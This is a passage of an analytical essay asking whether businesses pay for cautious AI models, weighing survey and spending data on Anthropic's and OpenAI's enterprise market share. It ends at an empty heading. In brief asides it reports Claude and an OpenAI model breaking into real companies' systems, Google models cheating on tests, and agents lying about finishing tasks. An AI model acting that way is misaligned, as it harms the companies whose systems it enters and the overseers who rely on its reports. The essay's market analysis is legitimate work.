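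It calls this a survey of chief information officers, although the respondents were 100 executives in various roles, all at vice-president level or above. They worked for companies in the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies. Each company had at least $500 million in annual revenue, and more than half had over 10,000 employees. The respondents were not a random sample, because an outside company picked them by screening its own database. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies further ahead with AI may be over-represented.

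The survey also left out AI coding startups, which buy enormous numbers of tokens to resell inside their own products. PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Get 80% of Revenue From 1% of Customers* reports that two coding tools, Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot, brought in about $1.2 billion of Anthropic's revenue when it reached $5 billion in 2025. Leaving out customers like Cursor has the same effect as dropping the software startup from the ten companies above. Menlo, by contrast, included startups and gave heavy users more weight.

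Both investors may therefore have described their own samples accurately. The conflict of interest could still have influenced which companies they surveyed, and each firm's choice favoured its own investment. Andreessen Horowitz has some support, at least on the breadth of adoption. Wang and colleagues also cite a panel of about 1,000 medium-sized and large companies from the data firm Yipit, in which around 85% used OpenAI and nearly 55% used Anthropic.

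Just before Anthropic's fastest growth, the executives expected little change. They predicted that in 2026 OpenAI would have 53% of the market and Anthropic and Google 18% each, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*.

This result counts against the idea that enterprise buyers reward caution. Multinational banks, manufacturers and healthcare companies have reputations to protect and regulators to satisfy, so they should value a careful model more than most startups do. Yet in January 2026 they were still spending more on OpenAI than on Anthropic. The result isn't decisive, because large companies buy slowly. Wang and colleagues found that many were still running older OpenAI models because they had adopted them early and the models worked well enough.

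### What companies paid, according to Ramp

Ramp supplies corporate cards and software for paying bills, so it can see what its customers buy without asking them. Ramp (2025) started its AI index with data from more than 30,000 American businesses. A business counts as having adopted a vendor in any month when it pays that vendor, so a $20 subscription counts as much as a $20 million contract.

The share of businesses paying Anthropic rose from 14.3% in October 2025, according to Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*, to 19.5% in January 2026, according to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*. In April it reached 34.4%, passing OpenAI's share (32.3%) for the first time, according to Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* (May 2026).

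A month later Ramp changed its method "to better capture enterprise spend on OpenAI and Anthropic", according to *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026), which reports a sample of more than 70,000 businesses. Under the new method, Anthropic rose 2.5 points in May to 41.0%, while OpenAI slipped 0.1 points to 39.5%. Subtracting those changes gives revised April figures of 38.5% for Anthropic and 39.6% for OpenAI. OpenAI was therefore still ahead in April, and the overtaking that Ramp had announced did not happen until May. The June release nonetheless described Anthropic as "remaining the leader".

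| Month | Anthropic | OpenAI | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 14.3% | 35.8% | Original |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% | Original |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% | Original |
| April 2026 | 38.5% | 39.6% | Revised |
| May 2026 | 41.0% | 39.5% | Revised |
| October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% | Revised |

The revision added about four points to Anthropic's April figure and seven to OpenAI's. Anthropic's 19.5% in January and 44.8% in October therefore come from different methods. Of the 25-point difference, about 15 points came before the end of April under the old method, four came from the revision, and six came between April and October under the new method. Almost all the rapid growth happened in the first four months of the year.

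Ramp also revises its figures slightly as late payments arrive. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) first put August at 43.8% for Anthropic and 39.8% for OpenAI, and Ramp (2026) later lowered both by 0.3 points. Anthropic's lead has grown unevenly since May. In September, OpenAI gained 1.1 points and Anthropic gained 0.2. In October, Anthropic gained 1.1 points and OpenAI's figure did not change (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*).

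Ramp's customers are atypical companies, which it describes as "high-growth, fast-moving, tech-forward businesses". *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) notes that large corporations, where Andreessen Horowitz found OpenAI strongest, are missing from Ramp's data if they manage expenses through a rival such as American Express. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), which republishes Ramp's figures, adds that they leave out free tools and don't reflect how heavily a company uses what it buys. Ramp sells a product for tracking token spending, so it benefits when companies worry about their AI bills, but this gives it no obvious reason to prefer one vendor.

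Businesses at first bought Claude in addition to ChatGPT. In January 2026 about 79% of Anthropic's customers were also paying OpenAI, and each vendor was losing only about 4% of its business customers a month, so Ramp concluded that companies were adding a second vendor rather than switching. In May, Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reported that 52% of the companies paying either vendor paid both, and that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another vendor. These findings are hard to reconcile unless many companies switched that spring, or Ramp counted some as switching when they had kept their old vendor.

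First-time buyers' choices are easier to interpret because these buyers have no old contract to keep. In early December 2025, OpenAI was getting 60% of what Ramp's first-time buyers spent on the two vendors. Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026) reports that by March 2026, Anthropic was getting more than 73% of all AI spending by companies new to AI. This is the clearest sign in Ramp's data that new customers had come to prefer Anthropic.

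Okta (2026), which supplies software for logging in to workplace applications, examined anonymised log-ins at more than 20,000 organisations. It found that Anthropic passed OpenAI in the number of business accounts in March 2026 and in monthly active users in April. These dates fall within two months of Ramp's, although Okta counted log-ins instead of payments. Okta's data leave out companies that reach models through a cloud platform.

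Menlo put Anthropic ahead in mid-2025, nearly a year earlier than Ramp and Okta did. If all three are roughly right, companies with a heavy need for AI switched to Anthropic first, and ordinary paying customers followed in early 2026. An explanation for Anthropic's rise has to fit both groups, because a coding startup that ran its product on Claude in 2025 may have had different reasons from an accountancy firm that bought a few seats the following spring.

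### Which platform companies build on

VentureBeat, whose article attributed Anthropic's lead to predictability, has since published survey results less favourable to Anthropic. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports on an August 2026 survey of 169 people at organisations with 100 or more employees. The survey asked about orchestration platforms, the software that controls which agents run, in what order, and what each may access.

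Of the 75 organisations that had OpenAI's agent platform, 52 (69%) named it as their primary one. Of the 45 that had Anthropic's, 17 (38%) named it as their primary one. Among the 162 organisations that named a primary platform, 33% chose OpenAI's, 24% Google's and 11% Anthropic's.

The gap between 69% and 38% would be too wide to attribute to chance in a random sample of this size, but the respondents volunteered, and medium-sized companies outside the technology industry were over-represented. The leader has also changed between rounds, from Microsoft in April and May to Anthropic in June, back to Microsoft in July and then to OpenAI in August. Marshall warns that the sample changed too, and calls the August figures a snapshot.

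The survey also measured the use of platforms rather than models. A company can run its agents on Google's platform and still pay to use Claude, because Google resells Anthropic's models. The survey would count that company under Google, even though some of the money went to Anthropic. Still, the figures suggest that many companies treat Anthropic's platform as an extra they could drop without rebuilding much. They may yet commit to it, since 36 organisations said they were considering it for the coming year, nearly as many as the 45 already using it.

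| Source | Companies counted | Measure | Result | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, 2026 | Businesses buying models through APIs | Spending share | Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 31% | Investor in Anthropic |
| Wang and colleagues, January 2026 | 100 very large companies, no coding startups | Spending share | OpenAI about 56% | Investor in OpenAI |
| Kharazian, October 2026 | US businesses that use Ramp | Adoption rate | Anthropic 44.8%, OpenAI 40.6% | Ramp sells software for tracking AI spending |
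| Marshall, August 2026 | 162 organisations with 100 or more employees | Primary agent platform | OpenAI 33%, Anthropic 11% | None apparent |

The surveys' dates matter as well as their methods. Andreessen Horowitz surveyed executives before the surge of early 2026, so its 56% can't show where large companies stand now. An early date can't explain the August survey's result, because Anthropic had already passed OpenAI in adoption by then.

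### Where most of the money comes from

Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, calculates that 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive from companies in Ramp's data. PYMNTS quotes Kharazian as saying that no other software category Ramp tracks is so concentrated. In October the top 1% spent a median of $10,200 per employee per month on AI, more than 600 times the $16.32 spent by the median company.

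Ramp's sample has more than 85,000 businesses, and about 57% of them pay for AI, so the top 1% of paying customers is fewer than 500 companies. A vendor's share of spending in Ramp's data therefore depends mostly on what a few hundred customers decide. If the top 1% gave 70% of their AI spending to Anthropic and every other customer bought only from OpenAI, Anthropic would still have 56% of all spending. The real market is far less lopsided, since Anthropic also leads on adoption, but a 55% share of spending would be compatible with either situation.

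Shares based on so few customers can also change quickly. Ramp tracks weekly token spending for customers of its tracking product, a smaller group that it says is not representative of its total AI spending. Anthropic's share in this group rose from 51.3% in late September to 60.5% in late October, while OpenAI's fell from 44.2% to 35.1%. Yet Kharazian found that over the whole of October, spending on OpenAI's tokens grew by 2.1% and spending on Anthropic's by only 0.5%. Much of the weekly swing was probably noise, or a short-lived change at a few big accounts. Marshall reports that in September, spending on OpenAI's models overtook spending on Anthropic's for the first time since February 2024 on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to whichever model they select.

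The biggest spenders also fit poorly with Daniela Amodei's explanation that safety sells because businesses are risk averse. According to Kharazian, they are largely venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services, and investors fund such companies to take risks. Some of the financial firms may be as careful as banks, and a startup whose product runs on Claude may well pay for predictability, though not necessarily for caution.

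Kharazian also finds that spending within this group tends to rise and fall together. If venture funding fell sharply, many of these companies would have to cut their AI budgets at the same time, and Anthropic could lose revenue even if none of them thought less of Claude.

The adoption rate is better evidence about ordinary businesses than spending is, because it counts each company once. Anthropic leads by about four points in adoption, compared with 24 points in Menlo's spending figures. But at $16.32 per employee per month, the median company can afford to try both vendors, so its decision to pay Anthropic doesn't show that it has compared how carefully their models behave.

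## The reasons buyers give for their choice

Premise 3 is that spending moved to Anthropic because its models were more cautious or more predictable. One way to test this is to ask buyers why they chose as they did, and an early result seems to support it. Menlo Ventures' *2024* (2024) reports an autumn 2024 survey of 600 IT decision-makers. Companies moving to a new model most often gave "security and safety considerations" as a motivation (46%), ahead of price (44%), performance (42%) and expanded capabilities (41%).

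Safety's lead is too small to mean much. In a random sample of 600, each figure would have a margin of error of about four points, so price or performance could easily have come first in another sample. The ranking also depended on how Menlo divided the options. The figures add up to 173%, so respondents could evidently give several reasons, and Menlo combined security and safety but split model quality into performance and expanded capabilities. Between 42% and 83% of respondents must have picked at least one of those two, or about 66% if the two answers were independent. More companies may well have moved for a better model than for a safer one.

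"Moving to a new model" can also mean upgrading to the same vendor's next version, which isn't evidence of the vendor a company prefers. To explain why Anthropic's market share had doubled that year, Menlo pointed to companies that left GPT-4 once Claude 3.5 Sonnet had become "state-of-the-art".

### What "security and safety" includes

Menlo does not define the phrase, and an IT department could take it to mean at least three things. Data protection is about whether the vendor stores a company's prompts, trains on them or lets its staff read them. Access control is about which employees and programs may use the model, and which files the model may open. Harmful output covers dangerous, false or embarrassing answers. A model's caution directly affects harmful output but has almost no effect on where the vendor keeps its customers' data.

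Buyers mix these concerns. A guide to selling AI products from Andreessen Horowitz lists a question about how a vendor logs prompts and outputs next to one about its safeguards against hallucinations (invented facts). A bank might leave OpenAI for Claude because Claude is available through Amazon, where the bank already keeps its data. The bank could truthfully tick "security and safety" as its reason even if Claude were the less cautious model.

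Menlo's respondents were probably thinking mostly of data protection. They cited data privacy in 21% of failed AI trials and technical problems such as hallucinations in 15%. Harmful content was not among the main reasons they gave.

Andreessen Horowitz's surveys also suggest that buyers who cite security mean the security of their data. In 2024, the firm found that companies liked open-source models more for the control they offered, including the security of their own data, than for their low cost. Companies can run an open model on their own computers, so no vendor sees their data. But anyone can remove an open model's safeguards, so security would have been an odd reason to choose one if buyers had meant a model that refuses harmful requests. By January 2026, Wang and colleagues were reporting data security as a reason to prefer closed models instead, which they called surprising.

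### Different people give different reasons

Nine months after the 2024 survey, Menlo published a finding under the heading "Enterprises Switch Models for Performance, Not Price". The respondents this time were technical leaders who build AI applications. Part of Menlo's evidence was that 45% of Anthropic's users had moved to Claude 4 Sonnet within a month of Claude 4's release. But a customer who upgrades from one Claude model to the next has not compared Anthropic's caution with that of other companies. The finding is therefore better evidence that buyers don't switch for price than that they don't switch for safety, which the heading does not mention.

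Even on price, buyers' answers depend on their role, since engineers have to make the model work and finance chiefs have to pay for it. Dataiku, which sells software for running several vendors' models side by side, reports a Harris Poll of 600 chief information officers in which 55% had switched model providers at least once, mainly to cut costs. PYMNTS's *The AI Model Most Favored by Enterprises Is Not What You Think* describes a 2024 survey of chief financial officers in which 46.7% named high costs as a drawback of generative AI, second only to the difficulty of integrating it (48.3%).

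*How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 chief information officers in May 2025 and found that security and cost had gained ground on accuracy and reliability as reasons for choosing a model. It attributes this change to buyers' growing confidence that the models work. One leader said that "for most tasks, all the models perform well enough now," so price had become much more important. Yet Anthropic was gaining business customers during the same period, and if its reliability attracted them, one might have expected buyers to talk about reliability more.

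The same investors' next survey asked executives at very large companies about particular uses. For software development and data analysis, where Anthropic led, Wang and colleagues found that these executives consistently cited rapid gains in capability. Where they had the option, 65% preferred established software suppliers, citing trust, integration with existing systems and easier purchasing. Microsoft benefited most from this preference. A company that cares a great deal about trust can therefore act on it by buying from a supplier it already knows well.

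Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* surveyed more than 500 technical leaders in late 2025. The challenges it highlights are integration (46%), data quality (42%) and getting staff to change how they work (39%). None of these concerns how reckless or cautious the models are. Menlo's and Andreessen Horowitz's discussions of why companies chose their models in 2025 don't mention refusals either, although false refusals are the form of caution that users complain about most.

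### How worried companies protect themselves

By late 2026 executives were expressing more concern about what agents might do. In a December survey by EY (2026), a professional services firm, senior American leaders said they were willing to accept higher overheads and slower rollouts to protect their data, govern autonomous systems and depend less on a single vendor. EY sells advice on managing such risks, but it has less reason than Menlo to favour one model over another.

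These leaders say they will pay for caution, but mostly for precautions their own companies take, such as restricting what an agent can access or having an employee approve its actions. A company can do either with any model. Another precaution, reducing dependence on one vendor, would even lead some of Anthropic's customers to give part of their business to a rival.

Other surveys show the same preference for home-made controls. *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) covers a survey of more than 300 security professionals, who most often secured AI with general-purpose tools and processes they already had. Features built in by AI and cloud providers came second. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports that the median company was running three platforms for coordinating agents, partly because it did not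 fully trust any vendor's security and permissions and wanted to impose its own.

VentureBeat also asked companies that use autonomous agents whether they let the agents change live systems after automated tests alone, without human review. Plumb (2026) reports in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* that 56% allowed this for some changes or were preparing to within a year in August 2026, down from 75% in July. Anthropic had disclosed its models' break-ins on July 30, which may have made some respondents more careful. A change in who answered could also account for part of the fall, since 19 points is a lot for one month. Companies that insist on human review have a partial substitute for a restrained model, but they may also pay more for a predictable one because it gives reviewers less to correct.

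The best evidence that predictability is worth money is the amount of engineering work it takes to replace a model. In an October survey reported in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026), 47% of respondents worked for companies that had replaced the model in a live system during the past year. Of these, 70% said the change had taken at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 36% said more than a month. Only 13% found it nearly effortless. If three engineers each spend a month adapting a system to a new model, the company loses a quarter of an engineer's working year, and it may have to repeat the work when the next model arrives. A vendor whose new models behaved like its old ones could save its customers much of that work.

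The desire for predictable behaviour benefits whichever vendor a company already uses. One leader told Wang and colleagues that "all the prompts have been tuned for OpenAI", which made changing models a large engineering task. For that company, that desire was a reason to stay with OpenAI. It can better explain why customers stay with Anthropic than why they first chose it.

### What Claude's customers say

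VentureBeat supported its case for predictability by citing customers, mainly Simon Smith, who runs generative AI at Klick Health, a health marketing company. Smith wrote on X of "turning to Claude for a lot of business output" because its writing had suffered less as the model became more intelligent. Smith found OpenAI's GPT-5.2 "more mechanical than its predecessor" and was increasingly dissatisfied with trying to adjust its personality.

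This is good evidence that an experienced user noticed and disliked a change in style between versions, which gives some support to the idea that consistency matters. But Smith was judging the quality of the prose and did not mention refusals, harmful output or Anthropic's attitude to safety. Smith also picks a different model for each job, and thought that GPT-5.2's more powerful versions were probably the smartest available for research and strategic planning.

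Gunjan Patel, a director of engineering at the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks, comes much closer to what premise 3 requires. Patel said that Anthropic "prioritized safety and security a lot more than other LLMs" (large language models) and raised security in every meeting. Palo Alto Networks, which gave Claude to 2,500 developers, is a large buyer that compared vendors on safety and said the difference mattered. But Patel was praising how Anthropic's staff behaved in meetings, so this is evidence about the vendor's conduct more than about the model. A cybersecurity company also has unusually strong reasons to care about safety and security. Palo Alto Networks reported developing features 20–30% faster with Claude, which might have justified the purchase on its own.

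The software company GitLab said Claude stood out in its evaluation for avoiding "distracting, unsafe, or deceptive behaviors". VentureBeat calls this safety language for a reliability outcome. That is plausible, but the phrase covers both an agent that wanders off its task and one that lies about finishing it. The article's other two examples concern speed and returns. The drug maker Novo Nordisk cut the time needed to prepare clinical study reports from more than ten weeks to ten minutes, and the trading company IG Group recovered its investment within three months.

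Two of the five customers in the article mention safety. All five had already chosen Claude or come to favour it for some of their work. The article includes nobody who tried Claude and rejected it for refusing too much, or who picked OpenAI because it seemed safer, so the testimony can show that safety appeals to some buyers, but not how many.

### Why stated reasons can mislead

Respondents tend to give answers that reflect well on them. A head of IT can say that safety comes first without having to act on it, and this sounds more responsible than admitting to choosing the cheapest model or the one the developers kept asking for. The respectable answer varies with the job, and among engineers it may be "performance".

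The reasons buyers give may not reflect what later matters to them. In Menlo's 2024 survey, only 1% of leaders mentioned price as a concern when they selected AI applications, while 30% looked for measurable value. Yet implementation costs were the most common reason that trials failed, contributing to 26% of the failures. Some of these buyers may have sincerely believed that cost was unimportant until they had to pay. *Companies Are Investing in AI, Despite Trusting It Less* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a study by the software company Riverbed in which businesses continued to invest heavily while doubting the technology in certain areas. This may be reasonable if they check the output, but it means that a survey of trust is a poor guide to purchases.

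The people who answer a survey may not be the ones who chose the product. Of the 169 respondents to VentureBeat's August survey of agent platforms, 83 told Marshall they made the final decision on AI purchases, and another 55 said they recommended or influenced it. Many products also enter a company through its staff. Tully and colleagues estimated that 27% of spending on AI applications in 2025 began with individual users, against 7% for traditional software, and that the AI share could approach 40% if it included tools employees bought with their own cards. The coding tool Cursor reached $200 million in revenue before it hired anyone to sell to large companies. When an executive signs a contract for a tool that hundreds of developers already use, the company considered it for the developers' reasons and approved it for the executive's. Several information officers told Wang and colleagues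 that they had bought ChatGPT's enterprise version because employees loved it.

The reasons buyers give can also change faster than their circumstances are likely to. In VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), the share of companies that named the price of tokens as a factor in choosing AI infrastructure rose from 11% in August to 23% in September. Token prices are unlikely to have become twice as important in a month, though they may have become more important. A two-point lead for safety in a single survey deserves even less weight than this 12-point rise.

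### How an essential requirement can decide nothing

Even an honest buyer can name a reason that made no difference to its choice. Suppose an insurer wants a model to read claims. It rules out any vendor that keeps copies of its customers' data, then picks the remaining vendor whose model reads the most claims correctly.

| Vendor | Keeps copies of customers' data | Claims read correctly |
|---|---|---|
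| A | No | 94% |
| B | No | 91% |
| C | No | 88% |
| D | Yes | 92% |

The insurer buys from A. It can truthfully call data protection essential, because it would never have bought from a vendor that failed the data protection test. But it would still have bought from A if it had ignored data protection altogether. If a hundred insurers had the same needs, they would all name data protection in a survey, even though it hadn't decided any of their purchases.

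The requirement would start to matter if D improved to 96%, because the insurers would then be turning down the most accurate model. It would matter even more if A began keeping copies of the data, since A would lose all hundred customers to B. A therefore has a strong reason to meet the requirement but no commercial reason to exceed it, because spending another $10 million on data protection would not win it any more insurers.

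Caution might work in the same way. Businesses could refuse to buy a reckless model and still pay nothing extra for the most careful of the acceptable ones. Safety work would then make money for a vendor if it brought a model up to the minimum standard, and lose money if it went further. Even if all of Anthropic's customers sincerely cared about safety, Anthropic could still lose money on every precaution that its rivals skipped.

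Several accounts of how companies buy AI describe requirements that a product must meet before purchase. Felicis, a venture capital firm, reports that technology leaders need to see security, data governance and access controls before they approve a product. PYMNTS's *The Best Enterprise AI System Is One CFOs Are Allowed to Use* (2026) argues that a vendor's data retention terms can matter more than its model's test scores. Some companies insist on zero data retention, under which the vendor keeps no copy of their prompts and outputs, and they won't buy a model without it, however capable the model is. Such a requirement decides the purchase when only one vendor meets it, but gives that vendor almost no advantage once its rivals comply.

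Capability can be a minimum requirement too. VentureBeat believes it usually is: "Capability gets you in the door, but reliability wins the contract". The leader who found all the models good enough for most tasks would agree about capability, but chose among them on price. Menlo's 2026 report takes the opposite view, that "money follows capability". A list of buyers' priorities cannot settle this, because it does not show which vendors had already met each requirement when the buyers chose.

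### Measuring what buyers would pay

An experiment could separate these reasons by making buyers give up one thing to get another. Researchers have run such experiments on consumers, but no published experiment appears to measure what businesses would pay for a safer model.

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) comes closest to measuring what buyers would pay for a cautious model. Each participant made six choices between two imaginary AI subscriptions, with the option of taking neither. The subscriptions differed in their monthly price, whether people reviewed the conversations, whether the company trained its model on them, and whether the answers contained sponsored content. If enough participants accept a higher price to avoid human review, researchers can estimate what avoiding it is worth to them without asking directly. But the experiment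 did not vary how cautious the model was, so it cannot be used to estimate what caution is worth to buyers.

*PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised AI models, made the stakes more real by asking participants to bid for weekly subscriptions to four assistants. The researchers selected one assistant at random and compared the participant's bid for it with a cost price the participant could not influence. Under this kind of rule, someone who bids $6 for an assistant with a cost price of $3 gets it for $3, and someone who bids $3 for one with a cost price of $4 gets nothing and pays nothing. Participants do best by bidding what the subscription is worth to them, because a lower bid risks missing a bargain and a higher one risks overpaying.

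A version for businesses could offer purchasing managers pairs of equally capable models that differed in price, false refusals, unauthorised actions and how much their results varied from run to run. Varying these separately would show whether managers pay for caution or only for predictability. The managers would need to spend real budgets on models their companies would then use, because in an imaginary purchase they could give the respectable answer without spending any money.

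## Whether coding ability explains the growth better than caution

Purchases offer another test of premise 3 because they show what buyers spend money on (their revealed preference) rather than what they say they value (their stated preference). Anthropic has presented itself as a safety company since 2021, yet Menlo estimates that it had only 12% of the market in 2023. Its share later passed 50%, and a reputation that barely changed cannot by itself explain that growth. Either Claude became more useful, or businesses began to use AI for work in which caution was worth more to them. These explanations predict different patterns of spending.

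| | If businesses pay for coding ability | If businesses pay for caution |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic gains | After it releases a better model | After news that makes rivals look careless |
| What customers use Claude for | Mainly programming | Mainly work where the public sees the mistakes |
| Which rivals also gain | Those with good, cheap coding tools | Those with careful models |

Predictability could belong in either column, because a coding agent has to be fairly predictable to be any use.

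### When Anthropic gained customers

Anthropic made its first large gain in 2024, when its market share doubled in Menlo's figures. It released Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same year. Large companies told Wang and colleagues that they adopted AI in coding and data analysis because it had improved rapidly, and those improvements also dated from the second half of 2024.

The launch of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, fits the same pattern. It came out as a research preview in February 2025 (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). In Ramp's data, the share of businesses paying Anthropic roughly doubled in March, from 3.4% to 7%. Growth was uneven after that. Ramp's *Are we in an AI bubble?* records a gain of only 0.1 percentage points in September 2025, but in October, just after the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic gained 2.1 points. Anthropic's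 reputation for safety is unlikely to have changed much between those two months.

Claude Opus 4.5 followed in November 2025. Menlo Ventures calls it the first model that could carry out complex tasks with little human oversight, and reports that agents' traffic on OpenRouter tripled in the week after its launch. Businesses responded more slowly. Anthropic's adoption rate rose by about 1.7 points a month from October to January, then by about 5 points a month through April. The largest monthly jump was more than six points in March, four months after the release. By then Anthropic had also launched Opus 4.6 and Claude Cowork, an agent for office workers who don't write code. That spring, Ramp noted that customers had turned against one vendor or the other over policy stances as well as products and billing, so the companies' conduct may have influenced some of them.

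Release dates are fairly weak evidence, because Anthropic releases models so often that almost any jump will come soon after one. Neither the capability explanation nor one based on dependability predicts Anthropic's 3.8-point gain in April 2026. Ramp reported that Claude's users were complaining that month of outages, usage limits and worse results, and that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, did the same tasks more cheaply. Companies were probably acting on what they had heard about Claude some months earlier.

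### The slowdown in the third quarter of 2026

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue grew by about 47% that quarter, down from about 144% in the second quarter.

Most of the 47% probably reflects growth that had already happened by the end of June. If revenue grew at a constant monthly rate from January to June, that rate was about 34%, and June's revenue was about $5 billion. Three more months at June's level would have brought in $15 billion, so the actual $17 billion implies growth of only about 6% a month. Blodget (2026) goes further in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, concluding that Anthropic barely grew between July and September.

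Differences in capability explain the slowdown fairly well. Mowshowitz writes that people disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, while OpenAI's Astra model was impressive. Price cuts explain little of the slowdown. Nolan reports that cuts and contractual discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the two quarters, and without them growth would still have been only about 52%.

But Anthropic also disclosed on July 30 that Claude had broken into real companies' systems. That gave buyers who had chosen Claude for its caution a reason to hesitate, so growth should also have slowed if caution was driving it. Anthropic's adoption rate rose by 1.1 points in July and by only 0.34 in August. OpenAI's gains also shrank, from 0.23 points to 0.09, but its models had been involved in a break-in that summer, so cautious buyers had no obvious reason to switch to OpenAI.

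The heaviest spenders cut back in August regardless of vendor. Ramp found that spending per employee fell by 9.7% among the top 1% of companies, and it suggests that engineers' summer holidays and falling prices were partly responsible. Both would have slowed Anthropic's growth even if Claude had stayed as capable and careful as it was in the spring. The third quarter is therefore only weak evidence for the capability explanation.

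### What businesses use Claude for

The type of work that businesses use AI for is better evidence. Kharazian found that engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October 2026. Menlo Ventures estimates that businesses spend $77.3 billion on AI applications, including $34.0 billion (44%) on coding. Most of the coding money goes to AI developers' own agents, on which spending rose from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year.

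The 72% figure probably overstates the importance of coding. If an engineering team builds a chatbot for customers and pays the model bill, that bill may count as engineering spending even though the model writes no code.

Anthropic is stronger in coding than elsewhere. *Anthropic IPO Preview* cites Menlo's late-2025 estimate that Anthropic had 54% of enterprise coding, compared with 40% of all model spending. The investor site inter.capital puts OpenAI's share of coding at roughly 21%, compared with 27% of all spending in Menlo's figures. If coding made up half of all model spending, Anthropic had about 26% of the rest and OpenAI about 33%. Anthropic would have led OpenAI outside coding only if coding made up less than about 39% of spending. The calculation is rough, since the coding shares may measure usage instead of spending, but Menlo is an investor in Anthropic and has no reason to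 make Anthropic's lead look narrow.

Wang and colleagues left coding startups out of their survey and still found that heavy coding use accounted for a large portion of Anthropic's gains in spending share. Claude's progress in writing, reasoning and analysis also impressed the executives, so coding was not the only attraction. But users who don't write code spend much less. Rijo reports that they average under $75 a month on Claude's enterprise plan.

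Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI dominated customer support, general-purpose chatbots and search of a company's own knowledge. If caution were the main attraction, Anthropic should do best in uses like customer support, where a model talks to the public and can most easily embarrass the company using it. The researchers point out that companies adopted AI for all three uses early, when OpenAI had few rivals, so habit may explain much of its lead.

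Newer support systems would provide a fairer test, and companies have been buying many of them. According to Kharazian, customer service teams' share of classified spending rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. He doesn't break the figure down by vendor, but he thinks cheaper, faster models suit this work well. A cheaper model can still be cautious, but if companies choose support models mainly on price, they are saving money on the work where caution should be worth most to them.

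### Grok's growth among businesses

Business sales are growing quickly at SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division, even though its Grok models did badly in Gray Swan's tests of agents' restraint. PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026) reported that Grok 4.5 would become publicly available on July 9. SpaceXAI's adoption rate rose by 0.94 points that month to 4%, its fastest growth in a year, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. In October it rose by 2.2 points, to 6.3%.

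The share of businesses paying for any AI rose by only one percentage point in October, so more than half of SpaceXAI's new customers were probably already paying another vendor. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's share fell that month, so most of these companies seem to have added Grok to what they had.

Kharazian credits SpaceXAI's growth to a good coding product, a popular consumer agent called Grokbot and a large supply of computing power, and argues that the company is following the path Anthropic took. None of these advantages is related to caution. Buyers in October could not have seen Gray Swan's results, which came out in December, but Grok already had a poor public record, having praised Adolf Hitler in posts on X in July 2025.

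This is consistent with a reward for caution, because a business can value caution and still buy a less cautious model if its price or coding ability is good enough. Suppose Claude does a job for $100, Grok does it equally well for $70, and a company thinks that Grok's greater risk costs it $20. The company comes out $10 ahead by buying Grok, but caution is still worth $20 to it, and it would buy Claude if Grok cost more than $80. To find the reward, a researcher would have to compare the prices of models that do the same work equally well and see whether the less cautious ones have to sell at a discount.

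SpaceXAI's growth is harder to explain if every business insists on a minimum standard. In that case, several thousand of Ramp's customers either think Grok meets the standard or have not checked. However, a company may try Grok for a month on a cheap subscription without using it for anything important.

Google's results fit the capability explanation better than SpaceXAI's do. Google's share of API spending fell from 21% to 9% in a year, according to Menlo Ventures, and Wang and colleagues had found its Gemini models strong in almost every use except coding. The caution explanation makes no clear prediction for Google, because its models later resisted planted instructions very well but cheated more often than the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

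### Price limits what companies will pay for capability

Capability alone doesn't determine which models businesses buy. In August 2026, Ramp described Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as the best model ever to reach the market, but a month after its launch it made up only 6% of the Anthropic tokens businesses bought and 11.4% of their spending with the company. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at about half the price, made up 25% of OpenAI's tokens. Ramp concluded that companies had reached the limit of what they would pay for extra performance. Complaints about data retention may also have reduced Fable's use.

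Some companies had been alarmed by their bills. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* repeats a consultant's story about a finance chief who accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Others told Ramp they had made cheaper models the default for all their staff because these did the work well enough. Between March and early September, the average price businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 to $0.68, partly because vendors cut prices and partly because customers chose cheaper models. The most expensive models still accounted for 69.5% of spending in October, by Kharazian's count, so companies continue to pay for capability where they think they need it.

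Rike and Buchanan (2026) report in *AI to ROI News & Analysis* that in October Anthropic cut the price of its small Haiku model by 90% to match OpenAI's Luna. If businesses would pay much more for a cautious model, Anthropic could have kept Haiku's price above Luna's. Evidently it did not expect them to, at least for the simple, repetitive tasks that companies give to small models.

In the spring, however, companies had flocked to Claude even though Codex was cheaper for the same work. They may have paid extra for better code, more predictable behaviour or a product their developers already liked, but the price difference alone cannot show which.

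### Second vendors and cheap open models

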